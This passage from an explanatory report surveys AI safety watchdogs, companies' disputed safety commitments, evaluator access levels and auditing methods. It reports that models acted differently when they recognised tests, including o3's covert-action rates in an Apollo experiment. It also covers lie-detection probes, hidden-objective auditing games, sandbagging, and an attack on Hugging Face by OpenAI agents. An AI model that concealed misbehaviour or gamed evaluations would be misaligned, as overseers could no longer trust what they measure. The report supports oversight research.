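Fixed weights make a rating easier to challenge. Someone who thinks the search for unknown risks deserves more than 20% can recalculate the rating, which isn't possible when seven experts each use private weights. But someone still had to decide that Anthropic's justification deserved 10% rather than 20%.

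A rating of frameworks can also miss good work that a company never promised to do. In an earlier round in 2025, SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20%. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure, not safety. Its researchers look for 100 kinds of information, on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the model, and give a developer one point for each kind it has disclosed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some indicators and added some companies, so the fall alone doesn't show that any particular developer had become more secretive.

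Watchdogs also use one another's work in their ratings. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, though its own panel did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, adding newer papers because Zach Stein-Perlman had last updated the site in September 2025. If the institute and SaferAI both rate a company's framework highly, they may agree simply because they used the same evidence.

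### Disclosure is not the same as safety

The main weakness of the Future of Life Institute's index, which the institute acknowledges, is that companies control what they disclose. This makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. The institute couldn't rate how well companies protect their weights from theft, because companies rarely publish that information. It also had to assume that official company reports were truthful.

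xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the July 2026 index, the first edition since the original for which it didn't return the survey. Its safety practices may have got worse, or it may just have supplied less evidence. The reviewers did have specific criticisms, including that nothing in xAI's procedures linked a dangerous test result to a decision about deployment, but even that criticism applies only to what xAI has published.

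Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights. It said its customers can build in the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine its models independently. Mistral has a point about outside scrutiny, since hardly anyone outside Anthropic can inspect Anthropic's weights. But Mistral has published no safety framework, and outsiders can't learn from its weights which dangers it tested for before release or what result would have stopped the release.

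The index comes closest to measuring safety itself in its current-harms domain, because the evidence there includes models' scores on standard safety tests. But the institute calls these scores a floor, since they don't capture harms such as chatbots encouraging people to hurt themselves.

Ratings may still improve behaviour. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now answer it. That is encouraging, but Tegmark is not a neutral judge of his own institute's survey, and the easiest way for companies to seek a better grade is to publish more documents.

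### The study behind the July 2026 headlines

The summer edition of the AI Safety Index found that four of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This was one of nine key findings in a much broader assessment, but a July 2026 radio report, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), gave the impression that the whole study was about broken promises. The finding was also narrower than the report's headline.

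The finding seems to rest on the institute's experts' reading of the companies' documents. The institute didn't count commitments or measure how far each had slipped, and none of its 37 indicators specifically tracks changes in them. The finding hardly affected the grades. Of those four companies, only OpenAI got a lower overall grade than in the previous edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same grades, and Meta's went up. Anyone who used the grades to check whether companies were keeping their promises would have missed the finding that made the news.

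Public documents can support a finding like this well, though, because anyone with the old and new versions of a pledge to pause can see what changed. In Anthropic's case, the institute pointed to version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Comparing the versions can't show whether Anthropic would have kept the original pledge under pressure, or whether its everyday safety work has changed.

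### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

The simplest allegation was that xAI had broken a numerical commitment. In its August 2025 safety policy, xAI committed to deploying a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported a dishonesty rate well above half.

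AI Lab Watch spotted the mismatch. The Information reported it that autumn, in the week California's governor signed SB 53. It also concluded from xAI's documents that the company had violated its own policy. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so the promise xAI had broken was voluntary.

It is unclear how xAI explained the result. It might reasonably have argued that this sort of honesty matters less in a coding tool, but such an exception belonged in the policy. Stein-Perlman also accused xAI of trying to violate its policy "quietly", which is much harder to establish. Internal messages could show whether anyone at xAI noticed the problem before the release, and whether a manager approved an exception or nobody checked.

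### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The next case depended on the meaning of a sentence. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set out extra safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity capability. These were meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as having high cybersecurity capability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported The Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

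OpenAI's system card partly supports this accusation. OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm in the way a formal Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require.

OpenAI responded that it hadn't needed these safeguards. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

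If OpenAI is right about the wording, the dispute moves to whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, along with the judgement of its own experts. The system card contains evidence on both sides:

- OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
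- CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.
- Irregular, a security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations, and it solved none of those challenges.

The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On this evidence, OpenAI's conclusion was possible but far from certain, and an outsider can't establish much more than that.

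Internal records could settle more of it. Drafts of the framework would help show what OpenAI originally meant. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently" noticed the ambiguity, and dated messages would show whether it did so before or after it knew the model would count as high. The Safety Advisory Group's papers would show how seriously it had considered the evidence of autonomy. The California attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

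### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model would get a tier from one to three in each category, which would determine the protections OpenAI had to apply.

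OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project looked for the tiers and alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of the system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section for any of the four categories.

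OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet particular legal requirements. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework and had put Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity, "critical", so it hadn't ignored the risks of these models. But according to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. That was an awkward omission less than two months after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

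Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by opening the system cards, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them and kept them private or never assigned them. Either looks like a breach of SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its framework and publish summaries of the assessments it makes under it. Never assigning the tiers would be worse than not publishing them, because OpenAI would have released Astra without deciding how serious its loss-of-control risk was under its own scheme, and therefore which of the promised protections applied. A dated internal assessment would probably quickly show which happened.

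### How far the documents go

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Forlini that SB 53 leaves companies free to choose their own rules and only requires them to follow through. Watchdogs can therefore quote a company's own words, but companies also have a reason to choose vaguer ones. The breach at xAI was easy to show because xAI had committed itself to a number, whereas OpenAI could dispute what its wording meant. The Future of Life Institute complains that some frameworks lack measurable thresholds, and fines of up to $1 million per violation won't encourage companies to add them.

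Some groups get around this by testing released models themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's outside test of four models' safeguards, in which two held and two were broken for under $300 each. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December on a new comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. Such tests can prove that a safeguard on a public product fails, but a pass is weaker evidence because a more determined attacker might still get through. The tests also don't cover safeguards that exist only inside a company, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog relying on documents alone can often prove that an assessment is missing or that a company has contradicted itself, but can rarely establish whether a safeguard works.

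## What does access to a model's internals and training records add?

Deeper access lets an outsider look for faults that don't show up in a model's answers and check the developer's claims about how it trained and tested the model. How much this adds depends on the question. For example, seeing inside a model seems to help a lot in telling whether it is lying, but very little in measuring whether its decisions favour one group of people over another.

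### From black-box to white-box

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives an evaluator some, but not all, of a model's internals. The evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, or be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own examples). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these depths of access with the information and time an evaluator needs, and defines three access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level before it.

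| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model before release, including checkpoints, versions without safety training and versions with the filters off; read its raw chain of thought | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, the model's standing instructions, how well its safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
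| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model, change how it selects words, see word probabilities and the filters' responses | How the model connects to tools and data, how the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and change the model's internal activity, fine-tune it towards any goal, examine the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on which employees may use the model | More than 20 business days |

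A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give an evaluator AL3 access through a special interface.

Charnock and colleagues wrote the scheme partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They think developers could offer AL2 now. Relying on public information, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) as of January 2026. In at least one unusual arrangement, Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, employee-level access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

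An AI watchdog that buys access to a released model has less than AL1 access. The model comes with all its safety training and filters in place, so if it refuses to plan a cyberattack, the watchdog can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or is only held back by these safeguards. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the refusals. An evaluator with AL1 access can make the same request to a version that doesn't refuse. The developer may also limit how many queries customers can send, and they can test the model only after it goes on sale.

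### What the different records can answer

Even complete access to a model's weights wouldn't tell an outsider how the developer trained it, or what the staff knew when they released it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for material such as source code, training data and internal evaluation results, and report that developers rarely grant it. These records are worth treating separately, because a group that has one of them may still be unable to answer questions that depend on another:

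- Training data help an evaluator to work out what a model may have learned. If a developer says it filtered out dangerous biology, the data would show how much got through. They would also show whether the model had already seen the questions in a test it did well on.
- Checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. If a model starts deceiving users only after a particular stage of training, that stage is the obvious suspect. The finished model alone can't show this.
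- Internal evaluations let an outsider check whether the developer reported its results fairly. A low score on a dangerous task could mean that the model can't do it or that the testers didn't try very hard, and the transcripts would often show which. A weaker substitute is a statement from the developer. METR once got one from OpenAI confirming that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own, according to Charnock and colleagues.
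- Internal-deployment records show what a model did when employees gave it real work and real permissions. Charnock and colleagues' levels cover the rules on which employees may use a model, but not logs of what it then did.

Resolving watchdogs' existing complaints often depends more on records than on the model. For example, even white-box access to GPT-6 Astra wouldn't settle the dispute over its missing risk tiers.

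### How many tests would rule out a rare failure?

Black-box testing is good at finding common failures, but it becomes expensive when the failure is rare. Suppose a watchdog runs n independent tests and the model passes all of them. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

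(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the watchdog can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 clean tests. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 failures a day for a model that handles 10 million conversations a day.

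Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Prices vary a lot between models, but at an assumed $10 per million tokens, a short exchange of 2,000 tokens would cost 2 cents. Running 300,000 of these exchanges would cost $6,000, which even a small group might be able to afford. But the failures that most worry watchdogs tend to occur in long tasks where the model works by itself. At 500,000 tokens per task, 300,000 tests would cost $1.5 million.

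Someone also has to decide whether the model passed each test. At one minute per test, 300,000 tests would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Another AI model could do the grading, but if it missed half of the failures, the bound would double to 6/n.

The tests also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Testing 300,000 variations on the same 50 prompts reveals little about how the model handles anything else. The developer has logs of what its customers ask, while a watchdog has to guess.

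Grey-box access can sometimes remove the need for repeated queries. If a test comes down to whether the model answers "yes" or "no", an evaluator who can see the probabilities might read off a 1 in 100,000 chance of "yes" from a single query. This works much less well for long tasks, because a model can go wrong in too many ways.

Sampling is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could run millions of tests without hitting it.

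### When a model recognises a test

The 3/n bound only applies if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 30,000 of the 300,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the clean run is no evidence of how it behaves in use. A watchdog with black-box access usually doesn't know how many of the tests the model recognises.

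There is decent evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions (roughly, misbehaviour that the model concealed) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning midway.

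Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't reliably reveal whether it is aware of being tested. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, but explicit mentions of it appeared in the model's writing at a rate of only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

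Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal activity and to any tool the developer uses to make the model less suspicious. Apollo does this kind of evaluation for a living, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument looks sound. The o3 result alone isn't dramatic, since evaluators could run twice as many tests to account for a failure rate that doubles outside them. But the next model's rate could more than double, and an outsider with black-box access has no good way to measure the increase.

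### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Most arguments for deeper access leave out how much an auditor needs and whether something else could replace it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each probe's access, amount of data and size.

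| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to find | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input | Whether a model's reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Least access | Yes-or-no prediction | Yes-or-no prediction | Text of the reply |
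| Most access | Raw score and three hidden layers | Raw score and three hidden layers | Word probabilities and six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier here is a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. The researchers ran each combination of access, data and probe size 64 times to separate real effects from luck.

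In the fairness audit, more access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

The manipulation audit had the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the yes-or-no predictions, the probes stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing,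 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The last gain plausibly arose because this layer still holds details of the input that later layers have discarded, so it can reveal that the response belongs to a different input. More queries improved detection up to about 100 per model.

The size of these gains depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers had the imaginary developer choose a substitute input with about the same model confidence as the real one. In an earlier version without this matching, the raw score was enough to catch the cheating almost every time.

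Lie detection is the audit closest to what AI watchdogs worry about. The researchers used transcripts in which a language model had to say whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. In one of them, Llama said that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Averaged over the four models, the largest probes got these AUROC scores:

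| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Those and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Those and all six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given no hidden layers and 30 times as much data. Further layers added very little, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor who could see only the layer nearest the output would have had most of the benefit of seeing them all.

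The benefit of full access also varied by model. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, the text alone gave a score of 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Mistral was also the only model on which extra data could make up for the lack of access to the hidden layers. An access rule that suits one developer's model might therefore require too much or too little access to another's.

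The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, models that deliberately picked a wrong answer to one, and models that misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately wrong answers, the probes did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More training data often made the probes slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lies, and so did access to hidden layers when the lies were deliberately wrong answers.

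The probes had probably learned, in part, to detect traces that an instruction to lie left in the hidden layers, rather than lying itself. A model that deceives people without being instructed to might leave no such trace. So the 0.99 is good evidence that a model's internals contain useful information, but weak evidence that anyone can yet build a reliable lie detector from them.

The study is also limited because the classifiers in the first two audits took only five numbers as input, making them far simpler than a frontier model. "Compute" meant the size of the auditor's probe, not the cost of running the model. The highest level of access covered hidden layers but no training data or logs. Still, the results suggest that watchdogs can do some audits, such as measuring bias, without a developer's permission if they can pay for enough queries. Auditors could also use the results to bargain,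 since a developer that refuses to reveal hidden layers might agree to provide more data.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective and then challenge others to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to black-box access didn't.

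This is closer to a real investigation than the probe experiments are, because the teams had to work out what to look for. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which it needed, and with so few teams, some of the difference may be due to skill. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison in which white-box methods for detecting deception only slightly outperformed black-box ones. Deeper access probably helps with this sort of problem, but it is still uncertain how much.

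### Why developers refuse, and what might reassure them

Theft is the most serious objection, because a stolen model could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a hostile government. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, with support from Google, and listed seven risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Besides stealing a model, someone could use what they learned to rebuild its abilities, tamper with it, or get around its safeguards. Evaluators could also leak material by accident, have their passwords stolen, or still have active accounts after the evaluation had ended.

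Access can leak some trade secrets even without theft. Charnock and colleagues point out that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that evaluators who work with several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Access also raises privacy concerns because training data and usage logs can contain personal information. And it takes staff time, since someone at the company has to set it up, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release, when the same people are busiest.

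Researchers have proposed answers to each of these:

- To prevent theft, evaluators could work through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the company, using accounts that expire automatically and record everything they do.
- To protect trade secrets, evaluators could sign non-disclosure agreements and see only what they need for a particular test. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer system, could let them run an analysis without seeing the underlying material, but the technology is still cumbersome for large models.
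- For privacy, a developer could let evaluators put specific questions to a dataset without giving them a copy.
- To save staff time, a company could appoint one person to deal with evaluators and adopt standard terms, so that it doesn't negotiate every evaluation from scratch.

Charnock and colleagues argue that these measures would probably keep the risks manageable, and that the benefits might well outweigh the risks, since companies already volunteer for assessments that no law requires. Their volunteering shows that they find the present, fairly shallow assessments worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they would gain from deeper ones.

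The security objection is also much stronger for some material than for others. Weights, filter settings and transcripts of successful attacks could all help a criminal, but it is harder to see how one would benefit from knowing when a safety committee met or which tests a company ran before a release.

The proposed safeguards don't solve another problem for watchdogs, which is that an AI developer could adopt all of them and still give access only to evaluators it liked. By contrast, a nuclear applicant doesn't choose the engineer who reads its confidential documents for an opposing group.

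### What open-weight models make possible

A watchdog can get white-box access without anyone's permission if the developer has published the weights. The Future of Life Institute reported that, as of July 2025, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published weights only for lesser models.

With suitable hardware, a group can fine-tune an open-weight model to see what its safety training was suppressing, or to remove its refusals. The developer can't limit the number of queries, close the group's account or withdraw the model, so other researchers can repeat the work later on the same version. The work needn't be very expensive. Goyal and colleagues used open-weight models for their lie-detection audit, and extracting the internal activity for the main experiment took only 2.4 hours of processor time on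 high-end AI chips, though training all the probes took another 458 hours on cheaper ones.

Much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues cite studies that used them to uncover harmful behaviours and possible sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Open-weight models are also useful to watchdogs for training staff and finding out which methods work before they ask a closed developer for access.

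Open-weight models are a poor substitute for closed ones, however. Llama and Mistral gave noticeably different results in the same audit, so there is little reason to assume that a finding about either would hold for Claude or GPT-6. Developers of closed models also add filters and monitoring that a downloaded model doesn't have, and watchdogs often want to check those.

A group studying a DeepSeek model has roughly AL3 access to the model, but it may have less information about DeepSeek's training process and internal test results than AL1 would provide.

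### Terms of service and safe harbours

Testing a closed model can also break the developer's rules. To test a safeguard, a researcher usually has to try to make the model do something forbidden, which the terms of service often prohibit. In a March 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found such restrictions at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. Companies enforced the rules unevenly, and researchers who lost an account often had no formal way to appeal. The risk of losing an account can deter people who need it for other work, while people with criminal intentions have less reason to care.

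Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and responsibly report what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing protections to "academic model safety research", though the scope was somewhat unclear.

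Progress since then has been patchy. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially. A researcher who runs the same test on all five companies' models may therefore breach some companies' terms but not others'.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis" and agrees not to take legal action over it. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith.

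This would be a real improvement for watchdogs, but it has gaps. It covers only the systems of companies that adopt it, and only research that people report to the company. The information must also be used mainly to make the system or its users safer. That should normally include showing that a safeguard fails, but a company might dispute whether it includes testing a model to prove that the company broke a promise. The exemption from the terms of service implies that a company shouldn't ban a researcher for authorised work, but the statement doesn't explicitly commit the company to keeping accounts open.

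It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has adopted the statement. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and assigns their work. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, but its policy requires them to coordinate the timing with the company.

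The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

Automated enforcement can also block harmless work. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, a November 2026 VPNLab article relaying reporting by 404 Media, described users of OpenAI's coding agent who had received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One had been reverse engineering the software of Samsung smart TVs. An OpenAI engineer said the company allows such work and that the blocks were mostly accidental, but some researchers had already begun moving to open-weight models they could run on their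 own computers.

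## Do evaluators invited into AI companies close the access gap?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work on their premises with records that customers never see. Any watchdog can read the evaluators' published findings, some of which are more embarrassing for the companies than anything a watchdog could have shown from public documents. But each company chose its evaluators, agreed the scope of their work and can remove confidential evidence from their reports. Uninvited groups still can't make a company answer questions it doesn't want to answer.

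### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.

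On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise came after details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had unsettled the field.

"Employee-like" is a vague standard because two employees of the same company can have very different access. Anthropic later made it more specific. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

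The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised a public letter calling for independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. More than 100 experts signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. The evaluators would review AI systems, any harm these had caused, and how companies trained, deployed and oversaw their models and ran their safeguards. David Duvenaud, a signatory who used to lead an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, added that evaluators needed protection from retaliation and had to be free of conflicts of interest.

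OpenAI published its priorities for safety assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) counted four areas and seven principles in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a company broke a promise, because the company can use the extra time only to prepare its defence or rewrite the promise.

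Apollo Research, which wanted to become an embedded evaluator, made the case for the role in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its main argument was that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the idea "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

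### The dispute over publication

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

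The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the people told Reuters that the talks had covered having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Any such bar evidently doesn't cover whole organisations, since METR now has agreements with both companies, but it may still apply to individuals.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't apply to all of its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With newer firms, it kept a right to review and approve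 reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

These replies don't really contradict the Reuters account. Anthropic confirmed that it has a right of approval over some evaluators' reports, and the newcomers subject to it are in the weakest position to object. According to one contract Reuters saw, the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. If that is accurate, a developer can accept much looser terms than either company requested, but later agreements were stricter.

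Some of the dispute is inherent in evaluating models. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR's work at Anthropic a few weeks later was a clear example of this overlap.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR had sent six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

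On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement in unusual detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers many of the same points.

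| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Team | Six people | Six people | Number not announced |
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems and records | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
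| Access to employees | Works in Anthropic's offices | People OpenAI has approved, with a procedure for others | None mentioned in the terms |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no company veto | Two public reports | A public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
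| Right to disclose limits | Can say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether a finding depended on it | Can explain its conditions, and how redactions affect its conclusions | Can report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

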